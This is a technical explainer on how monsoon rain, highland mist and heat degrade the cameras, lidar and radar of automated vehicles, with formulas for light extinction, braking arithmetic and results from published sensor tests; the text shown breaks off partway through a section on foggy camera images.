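# Driving AI in monsoon rain, highland mist and extreme heat

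## What are these three kinds of weather, and what must a driving system see in them?

A driving system is the set of sensors, software models and controls that drives a vehicle or assists its driver. The sensors detect the road through air, and the models are trained to interpret their readings mostly on recordings from fair or temperate weather. Monsoon rain, highland mist and extreme heat all differ from that weather. Rain puts large drops in the air and a film of water on lenses and tarmac. Highland mist is usually cloud resting on a hillside, made of droplets too small to see individually, and meteorologists call it fog once visibility falls below 1,000 m. Heat leaves the air fairly clear and mainly affects the electronics and any sensor that relies on objects being warmer than the road.

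### From a sensor reading to the brake

Suppose a car is climbing a hill road at 60 km/h (16.7 m per second), and a lorry has stopped in its lane 50 m ahead. Four kinds of sensor might detect the lorry.

- A camera records the brightness and colour of visible light. A system needs one to read signs and traffic lights, but a single image contains no direct measurement of distance, so a model has to infer it.
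- A lidar sends out pulses of laser light, usually near-infrared, and times their return. The echo from the lorry arrives after a third of a microsecond.
- A radar does something similar with radio waves, in cars usually at about 77 GHz, which is a wavelength of roughly 4 mm. It measures distance and closing speed, in coarse detail. So-called 4D radar adds elevation.
- A thermal camera records the infrared radiation that objects emit because they are warm. It needs no headlights, and a person or a hot exhaust stands out against a cool road.

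Perception software turns these readings into a description such as "lorry, stationary, own lane, 50 m". Planning software then calculates how urgent the situation is. One common measure is time to collision. The European Commission's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), define it for straight-line cases as distance divided by closing speed. Here it is 3 seconds. The planning software selects a stop, and the control software sends a pressure command to the brakes.

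If the brakes engage half a second after light reaches the sensor, and the car then slows at 5 m/s² on the wet road, it travels roughly 8 m before it starts to slow and another 28 m before it stops, which leaves only 14 m to spare. If mist hides the lorry until it is 30 m away, the same car with the same software hits it at about 28 km/h. If a hot computer takes longer to process each image, every extra tenth of a second adds 1.7 m to the stopping distance.

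Nothing in the car has broken in either case, and the EU rules treat this kind of risk separately from malfunction. They define "operational safety" as the absence of unreasonable risk from missed detections and from disturbances such as fog and rain. They also list heavy rain among the critical scenarios a manufacturer must consider.

### Who is driving, and in what conditions

What happens after a missed detection depends on whether a person is supposed to be watching. The usual terms come from SAE International, an engineering standards body, whose *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines six levels, from no automation (Level 0) through driver assistance (1), partial (2), conditional (3) and high (4) to full automation (5). The most important division is between Levels 2 and 3. According to an SAE chart (2022), "you are driving" whenever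 a support feature is engaged, even with your feet off the pedals, and you are not driving when an automated feature is engaged. At Level 3, the system may still request that the person take over. A driverless taxi is Level 4 and has no person to take over.

The levels describe the roles of the human and the system and don't measure the system's skill. A Level 2 system may see better in rain than a Level 4 system, but at Level 2 a human is responsible for noticing when the system sees poorly. Automatic emergency braking falls outside the scale because it intervenes only for a moment. It still matters in a discussion of weather because it relies on the same kinds of sensor and is fitted to many ordinary cars.

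Every level of driving automation below Level 5 has limits. The European Commission defines the operational design domain as the conditions "under which a given ADS is specifically designed to function", where ADS stands for automated driving system. The domain can restrict place, time of day, road type and weather. ISO 34503, the standard for specifying such a domain, mainly covers Levels 3 and 4. Its scope, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, treats a Level 5 domain as unlimited. A system that cannot continue safely has to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. It is hard for a car to monitor whether the weather is within its limits.

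Regulators are now writing the idea into international law. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The rules require systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The law firm Sidley Austin, which reviewed the draft, notes in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that manufacturers must describe the weather and lighting in which their system is meant to work. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of a related instrument, draft UN Regulation 185, on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the parties object.

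A manufacturer could meet the duty to describe weather by writing "no heavy rain", but this would leave the limit largely undefined because "heavy" has no fixed meaning.

### How hard monsoon rain falls

Meteorologists measure rainfall intensity as the depth of water that would collect in an hour. In the British classes listed in Durham UK Weather's *How Heavy is 'Heavy'?*, steady rain is heavy above 4 mm/h, while a shower is heavy from 10 mm/h and violent above 50. The American Meteorological Society's *Rain* sets the upper limit of "moderate" at 7.6 mm/h. The German Weather Service issues its heavy-rain warning at 15 to 25 mm in an hour, according to the City of Aachen, and its criteria in DWD (2013) class anything over 40 mm as extreme. In Malaysian Borneo, the Department of Irrigation & Drainage Sarawak (2026) uses "heavy" for 31 to 60 mm. An hour with 50 mm of rain is therefore extreme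 in Germany but heavy in Sarawak, so "heavy rain" in a sensor test means little without a figure in mm/h.

*Characteristic features of hourly rainfall in India* (Deshpande, Kulkarni and Krishna Kumar, 2011) provides the best figures for India, based on recording gauges at 72 stations between 1969 and 2006. The wettest hour at each station ranged from 40 mm at Srinagar to 135 mm at Okha on the Gujarat coast, with 112 mm in New Delhi and 113 mm at Colaba in Mumbai. On 26 July 2005 another Mumbai station, Santacruz, recorded 381 mm in three hours, an average of 127 mm/h. The Independent's *Weather*, a guide to Met Office terms, describes showers above 50 mm/h as exceptional in the British Isles.

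Those are records, and most monsoon rain is much lighter. Deshpande and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Kochi, on the south-west coast, receives its average 1,940 mm of monsoon rain in the equivalent of 24 full days. That is 3.4 mm/h, which a British observer would call moderate. The island of Minicoy averages 0.7 mm/h. The monsoon is distinctive for how often it produces bursts far above the average. A study of 126 Indian stations, reported by Science Chronicle (2018), found about 200 events a year with more than 50 mm in two consecutive hours.

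The bursts are short and often come late in the day. Barbero, Fowler and colleagues (2019), in *A synthesis of hourly and daily precipitation extremes in different climatic regions*, compared hourly records from six regions, including India and peninsular Malaysia. More than 70% of each year's wettest hours fell within storms lasting one to five hours, mostly between late afternoon and late evening. A driving system is therefore quite likely to meet the year's worst rain in fading light or darkness. Hourly totals also average out shorter peaks that a camera has to cope with. For example, 60 mm in an hour could include ten minutes at twice that rate.

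### How far light travels in mist

One law covers light in both rain and mist. If the air removes a constant share of a beam in every metre, the fraction that remains after d metres is

exp(−a·d)

where a is the extinction coefficient, in units of "per metre". Meteorologists build their definition of visibility on this law. WMO's *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's guide to instruments, defines the "meteorological optical range" as the distance over which a beam falls to 5% of its original strength. Setting exp(−a·V) = 0.05 gives

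V = ln(20)/a ≈ 3/a

The contrast of a dark object against the horizon sky falls by the same exponential, so V is also the distance at which a black object keeps 5% of its clear-air contrast. Contrast falls because droplets scatter daylight into the line of sight. This extra light, which meteorologists call airlight, brightens a dark object until it matches the sky behind it. A camera in fog can therefore record a uniform grey even when there is plenty of light.

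The weather weakens a lidar pulse twice, on the way out and on the way back. This multiplies the return by exp(−2·a·d), on top of the spreading loss that occurs even in clear air. Headlight beams at night are also weakened in both directions. The table applies the formula to an object 50 m away.

| Visibility | Extinction coefficient (per metre) | Light left after one trip of 50 m | Light left after 50 m out and back |
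|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.003 | 86% | 74% |
| 200 m | 0.015 | 47% | 22% |
| 100 m | 0.030 | 22% | 5% |
| 50 m | 0.060 | 5% | 0.25% |

A lidar's range may be more or less than half a camera's, because a good detector can pick up a very weak echo, but light scattered back by the droplets may hide it. The 5% threshold is a convention. WMO records that Koschmieder, who worked out the contrast law in 1924, proposed 2%, which would make every visibility figure about 30% longer. A vision model has its own threshold, which may differ from both. Lamps follow a different rule, and a bright tail light can remain visible well beyond V at night.

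A textbook approximation gives a rough idea of how much cloud limits visibility on a mountain road. A droplet much larger than the wavelength of light removes light over about twice its own cross-section, which gives an extinction coefficient of a = 3w/(2ρr), where w is the mass of liquid water per cubic metre of air, ρ the density of water and r the droplet radius. For droplets with a radius of 10 micrometres, a plausible size for cloud, visibility is about 400 m with 0.05 g of water per cubic metre and about 40 m with 0.5 g. Low cloud commonly falls in that range, so the hill road in the braking example is an ordinary case.

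By the same formula, mist reduces visibility more than rain does for the same amount of water. If 0.25 g of water forms drops of 1 mm radius instead of 10 micrometres, visibility rises from 80 m to 8 km. Real rain has a wide mix of drop sizes, and WMO advises more care in applying the formula to rain than to fog.

Reported visibility can also be misleading on a hillside. The Met Office's *How we measure visibility* describes the usual instrument, which flashes a lamp into a small volume of nearby air and measures the light scattered forward. The reading represents the surrounding air only if that air is uniform. Cloud on a slope is often patchy, so a car can drive from clear air into 50 m visibility within one bend.

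### What counts as extreme heat

There is no comparable formula for what a sensor loses to heat, and air temperature is only a starting point. Mitribah in Kuwait reached 53.9 °C in July 2016, Phalodi in Rajasthan 51 °C in May of the same year, and Phoenix, Arizona, 50 °C in June 1990. These are records, but summer afternoons above 40 °C are routine in all three regions. Weather stations measure air temperature in shaded, ventilated shelters above the ground. Dark asphalt in full sun commonly passes 60 °C, and a sensor behind a windscreen or on a roof is exposed to sunlight and generates its own heat. The electronics must tolerate the temperature inside the sensor's housing, which weather reports don't include.

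### Scoring what a model sees

Researchers measure how much weather harms perception with two standard scores, both based on overlap. If a model draws a box around a motorcycle, the intersection over union (IoU) is the area this box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two cover together. Many tests count a detection as correct when the IoU is at least 0.5.

Mean average precision, or mAP, scores the finding of objects. Suppose a set of images contains four motorcycles and the model proposes four boxes. Ranked from most to least confident, they are right, right, wrong, right. At each correct box, precision is the share of boxes so far that were right: 1, 1 and 3/4. The fourth motorcycle was never found and scores 0. The average over all four is 0.69. If the same calculation for cars gives 0.89, the mAP over the two classes is 0.79. (Benchmarks differ in the overlap they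 demand and in how they average, so an mAP from one is not comparable with an mAP from another.)

Mean intersection over union, or mIoU, measures how well a model labels every pixel in an image. Suppose an image has 100 pixels, 90 of them road and 10 of them a person. The model labels all the road correctly but also labels half of the person as road. The IoU is 90/95, or 0.95, for road and 5/10, or 0.5, for the person, so the mIoU is 0.72. The share of pixels labelled correctly is 95%, which makes missing half of the person seem like a minor error.

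Neither score accounts for how dangerous an error is. mAP gives equal weight to a parked car 80 m away and a child 15 m away in the vehicle's path if both belong to scored classes with the same number of objects. A fall in mAP from clear weather to rain is therefore good evidence that perception has got worse, but much weaker evidence of how many more crashes to expect.

### Why region and season matter

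Domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Weather causes it in two ways that need different remedies, and a score alone does not distinguish them. If a model was trained only on dry roads, wet tarmac full of reflected headlights is new to it, but the information is still in the image and better training may recover it. Fog that cuts a pedestrian's contrast below the camera's noise removes the information, and no amount of training on that camera's images will recover it.

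A driving system moved to a new region has to handle different roads and traffic as well as different weather. Indian roads mix cars with auto-rickshaws, handcarts and cattle, lane paint may be worn or absent, and standing water can hide a pothole. A proposal for UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, would address part of this by requiring an amended safety case wherever traffic laws or behaviour differ from those the manufacturer has already shown its system can handle. Under the proposal, a manufacturer moving into a new area within the existing design domain should have considered the conditions there.

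Even one country can contain several domains. Deshpande and colleagues count around 100 hours of rain a year in north-west India and 800 to 1,000 or more on the west coast, so a car in Mumbai may encounter as many hours of rain in one year as a car in the Rajasthan desert does in eight or ten. Nearly all of Mumbai's rain falls between June and September, so a company that collects its data there from November to May, when the roads are easier to work on, will record almost none.

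## What does monsoon rain do to cameras, lidar and radar?

Rain can interfere with a driving system as drops in the air, water on the glass or plastic in front of a sensor, spray behind other vehicles, and water on the road. The software may then miss an object, report one that does not exist, or put a real one at the wrong distance. For cameras, water on the glass seems to matter more than water in the air.

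### Drops in the air

The amount of light that rain blocks depends on the total cross-section of the drops in the air, which can vary at the same rainfall intensity. If rain falls at 25 mm/h and all its drops are 1 mm across, they fall at about 4 m/s. Each cubic metre of air then holds 1.7 g of water, and the formula given earlier for cloud droplets gives a visibility of about 580 m. If the drops are 3 mm across at the same intensity, they fall at about 8 m/s. The air then holds half as much water, each gram of it blocks a third as much light, and visibility is about 3.5 km, six times as far.

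Real rain mixes sizes, and meteorologists describe the mix with a drop-size distribution, N(D), the number of drops per cubic metre for each millimetre of diameter. The classic version, which Marshall and Palmer fitted to Canadian rain in 1948, is

N(D) = 8,000·exp(−Λ·D), with Λ = 4.1·R^(−0.21)

where D is the diameter in millimetres and R the intensity in mm/h. Λ falls as R rises, so heavier rain contains a larger share of big drops. If every drop removes light over twice its own cross-section, adding up all the sizes gives the extinction coefficient:

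a = π·8,000·10⁻⁶/Λ³ ≈ 0.000365·R^0.63 per metre

Rain four times as heavy therefore causes only about 2.4 times the extinction. *Wind-Driven Rain Effects on Automotive Camera and LiDAR Performances* (Pao, Li and Agelin-Chaab, 2022) gives the same general form, a = c₁·R^c₂, and notes that the constants depend on the lidar and have to be found by experiment, so the figures below are estimates.

| Rainfall intensity | Extinction coefficient (per metre) | Visibility | Lidar pulse left after 100 m out and back |
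|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm/h | 0.0016 | 1,900 m | 73% |
| 25 mm/h | 0.0028 | 1,080 m | 57% |
| 50 mm/h | 0.0043 | 700 m | 42% |
| 100 mm/h | 0.0066 | 450 m | 27% |

Visibility in a 100 mm/h burst of rain is still usually better than in cloud on a hillside. But the uncertainty is large, and monsoon bursts may not have the mix of drop sizes that Marshall and Palmer found in Canada. In *Probabilistic Rainfall Estimation from Automotive Lidar* (2021), Lewandowski and colleagues did the reverse calculation, inferring rainfall from the weakening of a lidar beam. Their results differed by 55% from those of a disdrometer, an instrument that sizes and counts individual drops.

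### What a lidar loses, and what it adds

A weaker pulse means a shorter range. If a lidar can just detect a car at 200 m in clear air, the formula and the normal spreading of the returning light give a range of about 125 m at 40 mm/h, a loss of 37%. *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate* (Cowan and Stowe, 2024) reports a similar loss, about 1% of the lidars' range for each mm/h. Cowan and Stowe drove towards a car and a dummy pedestrian in rain averaging 21 or 40 mm/h on the Virginia Smart Roads, a test track where towers can produce rain over a 200 m stretch. The agreement may be partly coincidence, since the measured loss could include the effect of water on the sensors. The 1% rule also can't hold in a cloudburst, because it would leave no range at 100 mm/h, where the formula still gives about 100 m.

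Lidars also differ from one another. In tests reported by the trade publication Driving Vision News, three lidars all began to miss painted boards 50 to 66 m away at a rainfall rate of around 10 mm/h, but their results differed greatly in heavier rain.

Raindrops can also produce lidar echoes of their own. Most of these false points lie close to the car, because a drop a few metres away can return more light than a car at 100 m. The University of Warwick's *Heavy rain affects object detection by autonomous vehicle LiDAR sensors* (2021) describes a simulation with rain of up to 50 mm/h, in which drops appeared as objects mainly within 50 m and the sensor increasingly missed real objects farther out. *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* (2023) reports the same false near returns from a physical lidar, which lost information even in light rain.

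The best data on false points come from Raisuddin, Holmblad and colleagues (2025), in *REHEARSE-3D*. They recorded data from a 256-line lidar and a 4D radar under sprinklers on an outdoor track in Germany, by day and by night, at 10, 25 and 50 mm/h. They labelled all 9.2 billion points, with "rain" as one of eight classes, so that others could train software to delete the rain points. The dataset is less suited to measuring lost range, because the sprinklers covered 112 m at 10 mm/h but only 28 m at 50 mm/h. By the formula above, a beam loses slightly more energy crossing all of the light rain than crossing all of the heavy rain. Wind also made the rain uneven, with intensity ranging from 8 to 14 mm/h within the first 80 m at the lightest setting. Researchers are still studying whether artificial rain resembles real rain. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (2026), for instance,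 compares lidar returns from a dummy at 20 m in both.

### 905 nm or 1550 nm?

Most automotive lidars use laser light with a wavelength of about 905 nm, and a more expensive group uses 1550 nm. *Benchmarking LiDAR Sensors for Development and Evaluation of Automotive Perception*, a literature review by Schalling, Ljungberg and Mohan (2019), put the share of 905 nm sensors at 95% and cited a finding that 1550 nm is more robust in rain. There is no obvious physical reason for this, since raindrops are about a thousand times larger than either wavelength and so scatter both about equally, and water absorbs 1550 nm light more than a hundred times as strongly. The longer wavelength may benefit from eye-safety rules, which allow it a much more powerful pulse because the front of the eye absorbs the light before it reaches the retina.

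*Detecting the Anomalies in LiDAR Pointcloud* (2023) compared one 905 nm lidar and one 1550 nm lidar on the same drive through heavy rain. The 905 nm sensor produced more false objects because it recorded more scattered false points from drops and splashes. The 1550 nm sensor returned far fewer and weaker points, which the paper attributes to absorption, so it was more likely to miss real objects. It also recorded clusters of false points close to the car. With only one model of each, it is hard to know how much of the difference comes from the wavelength rather than the rest of the design.

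### Water on the lens or cover

At 40 mm/h the formula gives a visibility of about 800 m, so a car 80 m away should keep about three quarters of its contrast. Yet the long-range and short-range cameras that Cowan and Stowe tested lost at least 60% of their detection range at that intensity. A University of Galway experiment, described in *The impact of rain on image quality*, shows a similar mismatch. At 38 mm/h, contrast at 30 m fell by up to 70%, while the formula gives a loss of about 10%. The artificial drops may have been unusually small, but this seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. Water on the glass and bright streaks from drops near the camera could add to the loss.

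A raindrop on the glass in front of a camera acts as a small, strong lens. Because the camera is focused on distant objects, the drop covers part of the image with a blurred, displaced patch of the scene, and the software may miss whatever is behind it. A drop on a lidar's cover may reflect a pulse straight back, so that the lidar detects a false object almost touching the car, or it may bend the pulse, so that the lidar measures the wrong distance.

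Driving makes this worse, because a moving car runs into drops that would otherwise have fallen in front of it. Pao and colleagues report that a forward-facing surface receives 1.4 times the natural rain intensity at 50 km/h, 4 times at 75 km/h and 10 times at 100 km/h. This rise is steeper than geometry alone would give, since the volume of air a car sweeps through grows only in proportion to its speed. They reproduced nine combinations of speed and rain in a small wind tunnel, with a camera and a single-beam lidar behind a clear acrylic cover. Forward-facing intensities ranged from 6 to 194 mm/h. In the worst case, only small areas of the camera image stayed in focus. Large drops blurred the image more where they sat, but many small ones lowered the contrast over a wider area. The lidar's distance readings deteriorated only in the heavier rain. At the same intensity on the cover, stronger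 wind helped the signal recover faster, presumably by pushing the drops off sooner.

The tunnel tests the glass severely but is a poor test of everything else. The lidar's maximum range was 8 m, and the drops struck at about 30 km/h regardless of the simulated speed. Most front cameras on cars also sit behind a windscreen with wipers, which remove the water but pass through the camera's view.

### Spray

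A vehicle on a wet road throws up a cloud of fine droplets that can hang behind it even after the rain has stopped. Like mist, the cloud blocks more light than the same amount of water would as raindrops, and it lies directly in the view of a following car's sensors.

*SemanticSpray++* (Piroli, Dallabetta and colleagues, 2024) provides labels for camera, lidar and radar recordings from a wet airstrip. The test car followed a small car or a large van at a distance of 20 to 30 m and speeds of 50 to 130 km/h. At higher speeds, fewer lidar points landed on the vehicle ahead. In the camera images, the wipers, blur from the spray and overexposed patches from sunlight reflecting off the wet surface obscured the vehicle.

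The spray also produced false objects. A network that labels lidar points had no category for spray, so it gave those points other labels. After training on nuScenes, a collection of drives from North America and South-East Asia, it most often labelled them as man-made structures or trucks. After training on a different collection, it labelled them as vegetation. A truck falsely detected 10 m ahead could make a car brake hard on a motorway.

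In Piroli and colleagues' lidar tests, much of the shortfall in vehicle detection came from domain shift, such as a different sensor position, rather than from spray. Three detectors trained on nuScenes reached an mAP of only 0.22 to 0.53 on the airstrip's spray recordings. After extra training on airstrip scans without spray, they reached 0.79 to 0.82 on the spray recordings, but false detections in the spray persisted.

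A camera detector scored about 0.74 when it treated each image separately. Adding a tracker, which carries an object forward from earlier images, raised the score to as much as 0.79. A tracker can keep track of a car while a wiper hides it for a fraction of a second, but it can't help with a car that the detector hasn't yet found.

### Roads that act as mirrors

Dry asphalt is rough and scatters light in all directions, including back to the sensor. A film of water makes it behave more like a mirror, and *Safe Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather* notes that puddles deflect lidar beams. A beam from a lidar 1.8 m above the ground hits the road 30 m ahead at an angle of only 3.4 degrees, and at that angle water reflects about 70% of the light forwards, away from the sensor. The software can then mistake the missing returns for a hole in the road. If the deflected beam hits another vehicle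 and returns by the same path, the lidar records a point below the road surface and too far away. The water's surface also hides how deep it is, which matters in flooded streets.

At night, a wet road reflects a car's headlights forward instead of back to its camera, so lane paint looks fainter. The headlights of oncoming cars appear twice in the image, once directly and once as a long streak reflected on the road.

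*The Effect of Rainfall and Illumination on Automotive Sensors Detection Performance* (Li, Bamminger and colleagues, 2023) included a wet road without falling rain among its test conditions. The team drove more than 270 runs through an outdoor rain plant in Austria while other cars accelerated, cut in and changed lanes around the test car. A production camera, a 77 GHz radar and a 16-beam lidar each measured how far to the side the other vehicles were, and a more precise system supplied the true values. The table gives the average sideways error.

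| Condition | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 0.02 m | 0.02 m | 0.45 m |
| Day, wet road, no rain | 0.11 m | 0.02 m | 0.44 m |
| Day, 25 mm/h | 0.01 m | 0.05 m | 0.47 m |
| Day, 100 mm/h | 0.03 m | 0.07 m | 0.51 m |
| Night with lighting, dry | 0.06 m | 0.04 m | 0.46 m |
| Night with lighting, 25 mm/h | 0.09 m | 0.06 m | 0.55 m |

The camera's average error was largest when the road was wet but no rain was falling, which Li and colleagues attribute to reflections and glare. Averages can mislead because errors to the left and right partly cancel, so the interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the errors, is a better measure. Between dry conditions and rain of 100 mm/h, this range grew from 0.15 to 0.24 m for the camera and from 0.22 to 0.38 m for the lidar.

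These errors are small for such heavy rain, and the test set-up explains much of that. The wipers were running, the rain covered only about 80 m of track, and the lidar could follow vehicles reliably only to about 30 m in any case. The test also measured position errors only for vehicles that a sensor had detected, so missed vehicles did not count as errors.

### How far away detection stays reliable

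Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, looked at missed objects directly. As their test car moved along the Virginia Smart Roads, a camera took 1,231 images of a red saloon car and a dummy pedestrian at distances of 4 to 250 m, which make up the SensorRainFall dataset. The rain's intensity is uncertain, but 20 and 40 mm/h look more likely than the 64 mm/h given in the main text. The supplement gives the lower figures, and the report cited for the rate, by Cowan and Stowe, gives averages of 21 and 40 mm/h.

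The measure in the title works as follows. For every image, multiply the detector's confidence by the overlap (IoU) between its box and the correct one, which gives a score y between 0 and 1. Then estimate how the average and the spread of y change with distance. The Perception Characteristics Distance is the greatest distance at which

P(y > y₀) > p₀

where y₀ is the score the user demands and p₀ the certainty. Suppose that at 60 m the scores average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and follow a normal distribution. The chance of exceeding 0.5 is then 84%, so 60 m counts as reliable for a user who asks for 80% certainty but not for one who asks for 90%. Jiang and colleagues average the distance over many pairs of thresholds. These are their averages for finding the car, using five published detectors without any retraining:

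| Detector | Clear day | Rainy day | Rainy night | Rainy night, streetlights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 105 m | 57 m | 4 m | 5 m |
| Grounding DINO | 93 m | 87 m | 30 m | 34 m |
| DyHead | 71 m | 66 m | 22 m | 37 m |
| YOLOX | 73 m | 52 m | 24 m | 32 m |
| GLIP | 60 m | 43 m | 37 m | 34 m |

In daylight, the same rain through the same camera reduced one detector's detection distance by 45% and that of two others by only 7%, so the choice of software evidently matters a great deal. Cowan and Stowe found a similar difference. At 40 mm/h, a camera with built-in detection software designed for driver assistance lost only 20%, while other cameras they tested lost 60% or more.

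On the rainy night, four of the five detectors had average detection distances shorter than the roughly 36 m that the car in the earlier braking example needs to stop from 60 km/h. But those averages include very strict thresholds, and an emergency brake would respond to a weaker detection and so act from farther away. Jiang and colleagues also recorded no clear night, so the effect of rain can't be separated from that of darkness.

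In 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and condition, the average distance was shorter for the pedestrian than for the car. The pedestrian averages were 14 to 27 m on the clear day and 5 to 24 m on the rainy night. Streetlights lengthened the distance for the car with four of the five detectors, but shortened it for the pedestrian with all five. Reflections from the wet road might be responsible, although the paper does not test this. One detector did better with the pedestrian on the rainy day than on the clear day, but the samples were small and came from one track.

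The measure is still useful because a conventional score may not show how detection fails with distance. On the rainy night, DyHead had the best average precision for the car but was reliable only out to 22 m, while GLIP was reliable out to 37 m.

There is less evidence on complete cars. The American Automobile Association (AAA)'s *Effect of Environmental Factors on ADAS Sensor Performance* (2021) tested four popular crossover models in simulated rain. Butcher (2021) reports in *AAA research reveals that heavy rain often defeats ADAS functions* that emergency braking ended in a collision in 17% of the runs at 40 km/h.

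### Losing track of the car's own movement

A camera can also help a car work out where it is. In visual odometry, software picks out distinctive points in one image, such as the corner of a window, finds them again in the next, and calculates how the camera moved. A raindrop on the lens disrupts this calculation because it stays in the same place in the image while the rest of the scene moves. Glare can hide the points completely.

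*Evaluating Visual Odometry Methods for Autonomous Driving in Rain* (Tan, Prasetyo and colleagues, 2023) tested seven single-camera methods on recordings from Oxford, Munich and Singapore. Only the three Singapore drives were in heavy rain. The three methods that choose points by hand-written rules failed on every Singapore drive, either losing track midway or starting late. Two of them had been the most accurate of the seven on a clear day in Oxford, with errors of just over 1 m across the first 500 m. The four methods that use trained networks mostly kept going in Singapore. The best two, DF-VO and a modified DROID-SLAM, had errors of 4 to 14 m over the same distance, which could put the car several lanes away from its true position. Over the full Singapore routes, the best two-camera result on each drive had an error of 22 to 32 m.

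Those figures make the results look somewhat better than they were, because Tan and colleagues first shifted, rotated and scaled each estimated path to fit the true one. They also had no clear-weather drive on the Singapore roads for comparison. They graded rain by how blurred the images were instead of in mm/h, and blur did not correlate clearly with error.

The methods that kept going are not necessarily safer. Software that stops when it finds too few good points has detected its failure, so the car can switch to satellite positioning or wheel sensors. A method that continues with a 12 m error may give no warning. Tan and colleagues conclude that none of the methods can locate a car in rain well enough without other sensors.

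### Is radar unaffected?

Engineers often call radar the all-weather sensor, and it holds up best in most of these tests. However, large raindrops block its waves effectively because they are close in size to its 4 mm wavelength.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) publishes the standard way to calculate the loss. ITU's *Specific attenuation model for rain for use in prediction methods* (2005), also known as Recommendation P.838, gives it in decibels per kilometre as

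γ = k·R^α

with k = 1.132 and α = 0.7177 at 77 GHz for horizontally polarised waves. (A loss of 3 dB halves the power and 10 dB leaves a tenth.) For a vehicle 100 m away, the signal travels 0.2 km in total.

- At 25 mm/h, γ = 1.132 × 25^0.7177 = 11.4 dB/km. The loss is 2.3 dB, which leaves 59% of the power.
- At 100 mm/h, γ = 1.132 × 100^0.7177 = 30.9 dB/km. The loss is 6.2 dB, which leaves 24%.

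The lidar estimates for the same distance were 57% and 27%. Rain in the air therefore weakens lidar and radar signals by about the same amount, which is surprising because radar is known for working well in rain.

Radar loses less range than lidar for the same signal loss, though. Its echo weakens with the fourth power of distance even in clear air, so a slightly shorter distance makes up for the signal lost to rain. If a radar can just detect a car at 200 m in clear air, these formulas give about 150 m at 40 mm/h, a 24% loss of range. Cowan and Stowe measured roughly 20%. At 100 mm/h, the radar would reach about 127 m, compared with 100 m for the lidar.

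Rain also reflects radar signals. In the equations that Li and colleagues use, the ratio of a target's echo to the rain's echo falls with the square of distance and is lower for targets that reflect little. A distant pedestrian should therefore disappear from radar before a distant car, and Cowan and Stowe's radars did lose more range with the dummy pedestrian. In a simulation that Li and colleagues cite, rain at 150 mm/h cut radar range to 45% of normal. In their own tests, the radar's sideways error hardly changed with rain, but it was about half a metre even in the dry, and the tests were at short range, so they could not have shown a loss at long range.

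A film of water on the radar's cover can weaken the signal more than the rain in front of it. Li and colleagues mention "considerable loss" from such films but give no figure. Textbook values for water suggest that a continuous film only 0.1 mm thick causes more loss than 100 m of rain falling at 100 mm/h. On a real cover, the water often gathers into beads and trickles, so the loss is hard to predict and can change from second to second.

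Fog barely affects radar because its droplets are some 200 times smaller than the radar's wavelength. Even dense fog takes well under 1 dB from the signal over the same 200 m. A cloudburst, however, can cut the radar's range by a third, not counting any loss from water on its cover.

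## How far can each sensor see in highland mist?

Cameras and lidars lose most of their range in thick mist, while radar loses almost none. In one set of tests, when visibility fell below 40 m, four automotive lidars could detect a white board only within 25 m. Dark objects have to be even closer to be detected, so a car relying on lidar in such mist has to drive slowly to be able to stop in time.

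### How mist forms on a high road

Much highland mist forms when wind pushes moist air up a slope. The rising air expands and cools by about 1 °C per 100 m until some of its water vapour condenses into droplets. As a rule of thumb, this happens 125 m up for each degree between the air's starting temperature and its dew point, the temperature at which it becomes saturated. If the air at the foot of a hill is at 24 °C with a dew point of 20 °C, a car climbing the hill will enter cloud about 500 m up.

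Above that level, the mist thickens with height. In warm air, another 100 m of ascent can condense about 0.2 g of water per cubic metre. If the droplets have a radius of 10 micrometres, that is enough to cut visibility to 100 m. Mixing with drier air usually leaves less water. Cloud that formed elsewhere and drifts against the hillside has the same effect on a driver.

Radiation fog forms in valleys on clear, calm nights, when the ground loses heat by radiation and cools the air above it. The cooled air drains downhill and collects on the valley floor. The fog is usually thickest around dawn, when the pass above may be clear. Advection fog forms when wind carries moist air over a colder surface.

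Mist is patchy because the air in and around it is close to saturation, so a small change in temperature or humidity can create droplets or evaporate them. On a slope, gullies channel moist air uphill, spurs shelter parts of the road, and turbulence mixes in drier air from outside the cloud. *Estimating Fog Parameters from a Sequence of Stereo Images* (2025), which describes how to measure visibility with a car's own cameras, assumes uniform fog only within a small area around the car. Even in the indoor test hall described in *Predicting the Influence of Adverse Weather on Pedestrian Detection* (2024), visibility fluctuated between 17 and 23 m in fog with a nominal visibility of 20 m.

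Radiation fog usually has smaller droplets than advection fog. For the tests in *Benchmarking Image Sensors Under Adverse Weather Conditions for Autonomous Driving*, Bijelic, Gruber and Ritter (2019) used artificial versions with mean droplet diameters of 2 micrometres for radiation fog and 6 for advection fog. Cloud droplets on a hillside are often larger, perhaps 10 to 20 micrometres across. By the earlier formula, shrinking the droplets from 6 to 2 micrometres would cut visibility to a third for the same mass of water. At the same visibility, droplet size should matter much less to a camera or a near-infrared lidar, because the visibility figure already accounts for the light lost.

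### What mist does to a camera image

The standard model of a foggy image gives the brightness of each pixel as

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−b·d)

where J is the object's brightness in clear air, A the brightness of the mist itself, d the distance and b the extinction coefficient (a in the earlier formulas). The factor t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, use this model to add mist to simulated driving scenes, with b = 0.06 per metre for a visibility of 50 m.

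As distance grows, airlight replaces the object's own light, so bright objects look darker, dark objects look brighter, and everything approaches A. Airlight adds the same amount, A·(1 − t), to the apparent brightness of two surfaces at the same distance, so subtracting one brightness from the other cancels it and leaves t times the original difference.

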